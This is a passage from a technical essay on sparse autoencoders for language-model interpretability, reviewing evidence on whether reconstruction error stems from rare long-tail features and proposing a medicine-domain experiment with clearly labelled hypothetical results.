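The error is smallest at β = q, where it is q(1 − q) instead of q. At q = 1/4, the tilt removes a quarter of the error without using another active latent. It also leaves less error for a free latent to learn from.

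### A learning rule that compensates for rarity

BeFOND changes how a dictionary learns and how it selects active latents. For learning, it uses the natural gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the model's predictions instead of by how far the parameters move. For the dictionary, this means dividing the gradient by a matrix of how often latents are active, alone and together. In the simple case above, p(d − w) becomes d − w, so the dictionary learns rare and common features equally fast. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a single batch, when the active latents are held fixed and the matrix matches their actual activity.

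BeFOND chooses the active latents without an encoder. It starts by giving each latent a low probability of being active, then repeatedly revises all the probabilities, so that a latent becomes less likely once others have accounted for the same part of the activation.

With both changes, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Two versions that updated the dictionary with ordinary gradients had not reached that score after 100,000 updates, even though one of them chose its latents the same way as BeFOND. Each version had its own settings, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but tuning is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Adam closes much of the gap. The mean-field method, which uses Adam, reached 0.73 by the end of training, compared with BeFOND's 0.95.

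The benchmark suits BeFOND unusually well because BeFOND's latents are either on or off and the benchmark's features have nearly constant strengths, especially with the children's scaling switched off. In *SynthSAEBench*, making strengths more variable lowered F1 for every design tested, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. BeFOND's F1 might fall more than that of the other designs.

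Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. As width rose from 16,384 to 524,288, its accuracy at recognising concepts from a single latent rose from 0.771 to 0.789. BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained about 0.006 over the same range. The methods were much closer when the classifiers could use five latents. On a test of changing one attribute of a subject while leaving the others unchanged, BeFOND scored 0.827 at the largest width and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND took 12–14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

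Given the recognition result, the training method may partly explain the earlier finding that wider Gemma dictionaries were no better at such tasks. But the gain was under two percentage points, which leaves much of that finding unexplained. Neither test measures whether BeFOND found rare features in Gemma or reduced the part of the error that those features cause.

### Losing features to interference

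In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive the best solution for a simple autoencoder whose inputs mix more features than there are dimensions. The learned directions match the true ones, but the latents recover the features' true strengths only when the features are extremely sparse. Otherwise, the latents understate the strength of some features and miss others entirely.

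For example, suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of −0.3 and are active with strengths 4 and 1. A latent that projects the input onto the first direction gets 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.7, slightly less than the first feature's true strength. A latent that projects it onto the second direction gets 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the second feature is lost. This interference depends on how many features are active together. It still affects rare features, because common features are usually active when they are.

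Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to input dimensions that mix several features. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap, no encoder that reads each latent from a single direction can compute the exact probability that a feature is present.

Both results are about exact recovery, and the practical loss from falling short of it can be small. In the benchmark, interference is typically around 1 and feature strengths are 4 to 5, which is why simple linear classifiers detect the common features so well. Better inference alone may not help much. Vafaii and colleagues cite experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which replacing a trained encoder with an iterative method, while keeping the dictionary, did not close the gap in recovery because the learned directions were the bottleneck.

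### How a low L0 distorts the directions

The tilt calculated above also explains why an L0 below the true number of active features damages a dictionary. If a feature is present on 60% of the tokens where a latent fires, but the L0 limit leaves no other active latent to represent that feature, the best direction for the firing latent includes 0.6 of the missing feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in their five-feature experiment. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. With an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, the latent for each of those four features contained some of the first feature and none of the other three. When the researchers made the first feature unlikely to occur with the others, the four latents contained a negative amount of it. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless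 negative component for Harry Potter.

In their experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent, especially those for the most common features. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. When L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas a dictionary whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features. The researchers also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

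None of these 50 features was rare, since the least common fired on 5% of samples. The effect still matters for rare features, because a search for the direction of one could fail in a dictionary whose latents all contain other features. Widening the dictionary at the same L0 would not correct this.

### Implications for the long-tail explanation

In the full-width tests, dictionaries with room for every feature still missed rare ones, and different training recovered many of them at the same width. If real dictionaries fail in the same way, rare features without latents could make up most of the error without the dictionary being too small. Estimates of the width needed to reach a given feature would then be too high, because they assume that current methods use their latents well.

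Wasted latents could also make a width curve level off while learnable features remain. Dead latents alone can't explain OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, since few latents died even in OpenAI's largest dictionary for that model. But in the synthetic test, BatchTopK missed most of the rarest features even though only about 10% of its latents were dead.

The benchmark cannot show that real errors consist of rare features, because its activations are built as sparse sums of fixed directions, with no feature manifolds and no dense component. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that performance is limited by the autoencoders and not by the assumption of linear features. That holds for the benchmark, but on a real network both could limit performance. Random directions are also a questionable substitute for real ones, as the failed random-vector trial by Engels and colleagues showed.

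Failures on the benchmark probably carry over to language models more reliably than successes do. If a method cannot recover features under ideal assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to recover them in a language model. The benchmark also reproduces several known patterns from real networks, including Matryoshka's combination of good latents and poor reconstruction. A success, however, may depend on a property of the generated data, such as features with nearly constant strengths.

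The benchmark differs most from a real language model in how rare its rarest features are. They fire once in 2,000 samples, or about once in each of BeFOND's training batches. Concepts at the limit of what the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had learned occur about once in 12 million tokens, so they would appear in only about one in 6,000 batches of that size. A better learning rule can learn more from each example, but it can't learn a feature's direction from batches in which the feature never appears.

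## Searching for the missing features with targeted data

A dictionary can't learn a feature that its training text almost never contains. Researchers can instead train a dictionary on passages in which a rare subject is common, leaving the network unchanged. If missing features cause the error on that subject, the error should fall. The test can also show whether a dictionary missed a rare concept or the network never formed a feature for it, which the frequency thresholds for Claude 3 Sonnet did not settle.

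### Adding text on one subject

Researchers at Anthropic described a small experiment of this kind in an informal note in September 2024. They looked for latents in Claude 3 Sonnet specific to biological weapons and found few, even in their dictionary of 34 million. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. They then added synthetic documents about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on text about modifying pathogens.

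The network was the same in both cases, so it must already have represented something that distinguishes this text. The dictionary had not learned it because of the data it was trained on. But the note does not report how much the error fell. The new latents might also be finer divisions of a general latent, or respond partly to the style of the synthetic documents.

### Selecting data and favouring rare concepts

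Muhamed, Diab and Smith developed a fuller method in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a general dictionary and a small sample of text on a subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training the dictionary on what they find. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from scientific papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. The dictionary had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2b, which predates Gemma 2.

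They compared several ways of searching. One matches words, another compares numerical summaries of meaning, and a third takes the results of either search and ranks them by whether training on a passage would also reduce the loss on the original sample. They then replaced the network's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the network predicted physics text. Every specialised dictionary did better than one trained further on ordinary web text. The dictionary trained on passages found by word matching did much worse on physics questions and answers than on papers, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to the format of papers.

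The same researchers also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few badly reconstructed tokens matter little. They instead minimise

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(t · loss))

where t is called the tilt. With t near zero, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Ordinary training weights them equally, but with a tilt of 1 the last token gets about 95% of the weight.

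In a test on a tiny language model, with dictionaries of only 64 latents, tilting lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. Tokens with massive activations or many active features also have large losses, so a large loss isn't always a sign of a rare feature. Tilted training also produced latents that fire more broadly, which one would not expect if it had only isolated rare features.

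The researchers counted rare concepts by looking at the ten words that each latent's direction most encourages the network to predict. The specialised dictionary covered more of the rare words in physics papers, and tilting increased the coverage further. This method measures how many words the latents are associated with, but not whether the latents fire on those words or how much error they remove.

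Their practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. Removing gender latents reduces that reliance. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones, which had 908 active latents compared with 602. The difference almost disappeared after the classifier was retrained (89.0% against 89.5%). The result shows that specialised dictionaries can be useful, but not that rare features were missing, because gender is hardly a rare feature. The comparisons here measure prediction quality and accuracy, not the share of the reconstruction error removed.

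### How much of the error disappears

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby found that their medical dictionaries for Gemma 2 explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general ones at the same L0. If a general dictionary explained, say, 75% of the variance on medical text, the medical one would remove about 45–60% of the remaining error if the 15–20% is a relative gain, or 60–80% if it is in percentage points.

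This result may support the long-tail explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the text was unusually uniform. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers gave all the examples a similar layout. A dictionary could improve a lot by learning this layout, which is common in the text but not medical. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens available, leaving little new text for testing. The widest dictionary had about one latent for every 47 training tokens, enough to learn particular combinations of features that recur in the questions.

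Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general dictionary fixed and trained a second one to predict its error from the original activation. They then added this prediction to the general dictionary's reconstruction. The second dictionary had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and they trained it on a billion tokens from one domain. For comparison, they also retrained the whole general dictionary on each domain. The table converts their results into shares of the error.

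| Text and network | Unexplained, general dictionary | Unexplained, with second dictionary | Error removed | Error removed by retraining the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.284 | 34% | 62% |
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.449 | 0.298 | 34% | – |
| UN debates, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.307 | 0.226 | 26% | 51% |
| UN debates, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.332 | 0.244 | 27% | – |
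| Russian, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.545 | 0.275 | 50% | 69% |
| Russian, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.343 | 0.287 | 16% | – |

Training on specialised text reduces the error on that text, so the long-tail explanation passes one of the tests proposed earlier. Retraining removed more than half of the error in all three domains with about the same L0 as before, so a shortage of active latents can't fully explain the original error.

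However, much of this error arose because the general dictionary was applied to text unlike its training data. The Qwen dictionary left 0.281 of the variance unexplained on ordinary educational web text, and the second dictionary reduced the unexplained share on chemistry and Russian to about that level. The Llama dictionary already did nearly as well on Russian as on ordinary text, and in that case the second dictionary removed only 16% of the error. These results show that a dictionary does badly on subjects missing from its training data. The long-tail explanation also has to account for the 0.281 left unexplained on ordinary text.

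The retrained dictionaries went below that level but still left 0.150 to 0.171 of the variance unexplained in three very different domains, which is more than half of the error on ordinary text. Variance on different kinds of text isn't strictly comparable, and a wider dictionary or a higher L0 might reduce the remainder. Still, if rare features caused most of the error on ordinary text, one might expect less to remain once the domain's features had become common.

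Adding the second dictionary barely changed the error on ordinary text, but this is not evidence against the rare-feature explanation. If 1% of ordinary text were about chemistry, removing 14.5 percentage points of unexplained variance there would lower the overall figure by only about 0.15 points. Added dictionaries would have to cover many such domains before the total changed noticeably.

The second dictionary has latents for hydrogen chemistry and for oxygen in chemical contexts. The three general latents most similar to the oxygen latent were for numerical thresholds, people's names and risk-related phrases, so the oxygen latent doesn't look like a split version of something the general dictionary had. But oxygen is a fairly common subject, and a dictionary with millions of latents would probably cover it. Like stitching, this test shows that fairly small dictionaries lack some fairly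 common features.

Some of the improvement could also come from very few latents. For example, every token in a Russian text shares the property of being in Russian, and a single always-on latent could correct any error this causes. To rule this out, researchers could subtract the average error on the domain before training the second dictionary.

### Training on the error of ordinary text

The same idea works on general text. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight dictionaries in sequence, each on the error left by the ones before it. They compared these with a single dictionary that had as many latents as all eight together. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the sequence explained 99.5% of the variance and the single dictionary explained 94.8%. They had chosen settings to make the first dictionary alone explain about 90%, so the other seven removed roughly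 95% of its error.

Under the long-tail explanation, the error comes from a vast number of rare features, so it shouldn't nearly vanish after such a small increase in the number of latents. In the billion-feature example, going from 16,384 latents to eight times as many removes about 19% of the error with a frequency exponent of 1, and about half with an exponent of 1.3.

The likely reason is that the number of active latents also grew. Each dictionary in the sequence has its own limit on active latents, so the total L0 is much higher than for the first dictionary alone, and later dictionaries can represent features that the first had no active latents left for. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge the higher total but reply that the latents were about as easy to interpret as before. This addresses interpretability but doesn't show what the error was made of. The final dictionaries tended to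 have more specific latents than the first. However, the sequence was only slightly better on average than the single wide dictionary at recognising concepts from a single latent, and it was worse at identifying languages.

### Checks on a recovered latent

A smaller error and a plausible label are not enough to show that a latent matches a rare feature. The latent should also fire on new examples of the concept, preferably from a different kind of source. Researchers usually check precision by reading passages on which the latent fires. Recall is harder to check, because someone must first find passages that contain the concept, including those on which the latent does not fire.

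Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic used Claude to rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens. This gave them enough examples to measure recall for three of four well-known latents, and for those three they found some evidence that several latents jointly represent a broad topic. The fourth latent fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the passages, about 20 million tokens in total, did not contain enough examples of it. Random text is useless for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, so the test examples also need targeted collection.

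A second check is whether the directions had to be learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a baseline with 1,024 random directions that stay fixed during training. On numerical summaries of satellite data, it left 22% of the variance unexplained with 16 active latents, compared with 2.7% for learned directions, so a high explained variance does not by itself show that learning was necessary. Random directions do much worse in a language model's larger space. By a rough calculation, the best five of 1,024 would remove only about 1% of an error spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions. Koriagin and colleagues' second dictionaries for Qwen, which work in a space of that size, clearly did better.

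A harder comparison is with a supervised probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. If a latent does as well as the probe on text from a new source, it has captured the concept without labels. The latent may do better when labels are scarce, because the probe can pick up accidental cues. In 3,584 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any set of 3,585 examples, whatever their labels, so high accuracy on a training set that small doesn't show that the probe has learned the concept.

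A probe can detect a concept perfectly on new text even if the network has no separate direction for that concept. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and has no separate direction for red triangles. A probe that uses the sum of the two directions gives 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red circle or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue circle. With a threshold of 1.5, it identifies red triangles without error, although a dictionary with latents for "red" and "triangle" is not missing any feature.

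A probe will also find a direction for any chosen point on a feature manifold, but Olah pointed out in one of Anthropic's notes that nothing distinguishes that direction from its neighbours. To show that the network uses a separate direction for a concept, one has to examine the general dictionary's error. The error should consistently include a component in that direction on tokens that mention the concept, but not on closely matched tokens that share only the general features.

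The latent should also affect what the network does. Removing a latent for a particular drug, for example, should change the network's answers about that drug more than removing an equally long component in a random direction does, and should leave its other answers mostly unchanged. Absorption can make this test misleading, because a latent that also contains "medicine" will have an effect even if nothing in the network is specific to that drug. A better test changes only the part of the latent's direction that the general dictionary can't reproduce. O'Neill and colleagues mention experiments of this general kind in their discussion but give no results in the main text.

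### Controlling false discoveries

Anyone who tests many latents will find some that match a concept by chance. With 32,768 unrelated latents and the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 would appear related to it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. This method creates a fake copy of each latent's activity that has the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the concept. A classifier then receives both the real latents and the copies. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.

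If a latent is irrelevant, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. The method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar used a q of 10% on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Of the 512 latents tested, 129 passed as relevant to whether a review was positive.

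Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French grammar would fail this test even though it matches a feature. The method can also miss relevant latents, because it only limits how many irrelevant ones it selects.

The main difficulty for rare features is that the filter kept only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 latents for the test. The copies also come from a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly matches a latent that is zero almost everywhere. Targeted text would help with both problems because rare latents fire more often in it. With a q of 10%, the formula can never select fewer than ten latents, so it can check a group of recovered latents but not a single one.

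### Estimating how many features remain unseen

Targeted searches can find particular features but cannot count the rest. Besides the tagging method described earlier, ecologists can estimate the number of unseen species from how often each observed species turns up. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. The answer depends mostly on how many species were caught only once or twice. If many species were caught just once, there are probably many more that weren't caught at all.

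Let φ₁ be the number of species seen once, φ₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For a second trip as long as the first, a standard estimate of the number of new species is

φ₁ − φ₂ + φ₃ − …

With 100 species seen once, 40 twice, 10 three times and none more often, this gives 70. The estimate becomes unreliable for much longer trips. Another formula, by Anne Chao, estimates the total number of unseen species as φ₁²/(2φ₂), or 125 in this example. This is a lower bound, because there may also be species too rare to leave any trace in the sample.

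For long trips, Eriksson assumes that species frequencies follow a power law. The share of observed species seen exactly once then settles at 1 divided by the exponent. With an exponent of 1.3, about 77% of observed species would have been seen exactly once. If researchers could count features the same way, they could measure the exponent for features, on which much of the long-tail explanation depends.

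Applying this to dictionaries is difficult because a dictionary doesn't learn a feature from one occurrence. Researchers would have to treat each training run as a trip and count how many runs found each feature. Four conditions would have to hold:

- Someone can tell whether latents from two runs match the same feature.
- Each latent matches one feature.
- The runs are independent samples, with different training text as well as different random seeds.
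- Every feature of interest has some chance of getting a latent in each run.

The last condition fails for the rarest features, which no run would find, so the estimate would cover only features that the method can learn. Eriksson's version allows each observation to be a set of species, such as one day's catch, but the guarantees need sets of limited size. Here each set would be a run's tens of thousands of latents, and there would be only a handful of runs. Eriksson gives an extreme example in which all the animals live in one cave, so a search finds either all of them or none. Related features that depend on the same few documents could also be found all together or not at all.

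As with the tagging method, feature splitting would inflate the count. Suppose ten runs have found every feature in the network, but one feature is a manifold that each run divides into 100 latents in a different way. The manifold then contributes 1,000 apparent features seen only once. If 50 other features appear in exactly two runs, Chao's formula gives 1,000²/(2 × 50), or 10,000 unseen features, although none are missing.

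It is unclear whether anyone has published such an estimate for a sparse autoencoder. The nearest known application is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, in which Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search has not yet found. Two of their precautions would suit dictionaries. They break each piece down until its parts no longer have an effect, which limits double counting, and they estimate how much the unseen pieces would improve performance. For the long-tail explanation, the corresponding quantity is the error that unseen features would remove.

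### A protocol for one domain

No published experiment combines a measured fall in error with all of these checks. The design proposed here would do so for medicines, using Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and a general dictionary of a million latents. The domain should be narrow, because text about a broad subject such as chemistry mentions many things that stay rare however much of it you collect. Patient leaflets cover a limited set of medicines, uses and side effects, so almost everything in them recurs.

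1. List about 2,000 medicines and ask the network what each one treats. Keep those it knows and that ordinary web text names less than once in a million tokens.
2. Collect leaflets that mention each remaining medicine at least a thousand times. For testing, use a different kind of text about the same medicines, such as pharmacists' answers to patients.
3. Train three additional dictionaries on the general dictionary's error, all with the same width and L0. One uses the leaflets, one uses ordinary text and one uses pesticide labels. Train a fourth on the leaflets with fixed random directions. The ordinary text shows what extra active latents achieve by themselves, and the pesticide labels show what comes from familiarity with chemical names and official warnings.
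4. Subtract the average error on each kind of text first, so that one constant latent can't produce the improvement. Then increase the width, L0 and amount of training text until the error on the test text stops falling.
5. Take the leaflet latents that reduce the error most. Remove from each direction whatever the general dictionary can reproduce, and measure how much of the improvement remains. Test these latents on new examples, against probes, by changing them, and with knockoffs.

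The table gives invented results for the two clearest outcomes.

| Dictionary | FVU if the explanation is right | FVU if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With random directions | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| With ordinary text | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| With pesticide labels | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| With leaflets | 0.07 | 0.18 |

In the first outcome, the leaflets remove 0.14 more error than the best control, which is 56% of the original error. This would confirm the long-tail explanation for medicines if the latents responsible also pass the checks and rarely fire on ordinary text. In the second, the leaflets remove only 0.03 more, or 12%, and the error no longer falls with more latents, more active latents or more text. This would refute the explanation for medicines, because rare features are supposed to account for most of the error.

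A large fall in the error would also count against the explanation if it came mainly from latents that often fire on ordinary text, because the missing features would then not be rare. If the error were still falling at the greatest width, the experiment would not yet be conclusive. A proponent might reply to the second outcome that the remaining features are rare even in leaflets. To test this, one could repeat the experiment with the same amount of text but only fifty medicines. If the reply is right, the error should fall further.
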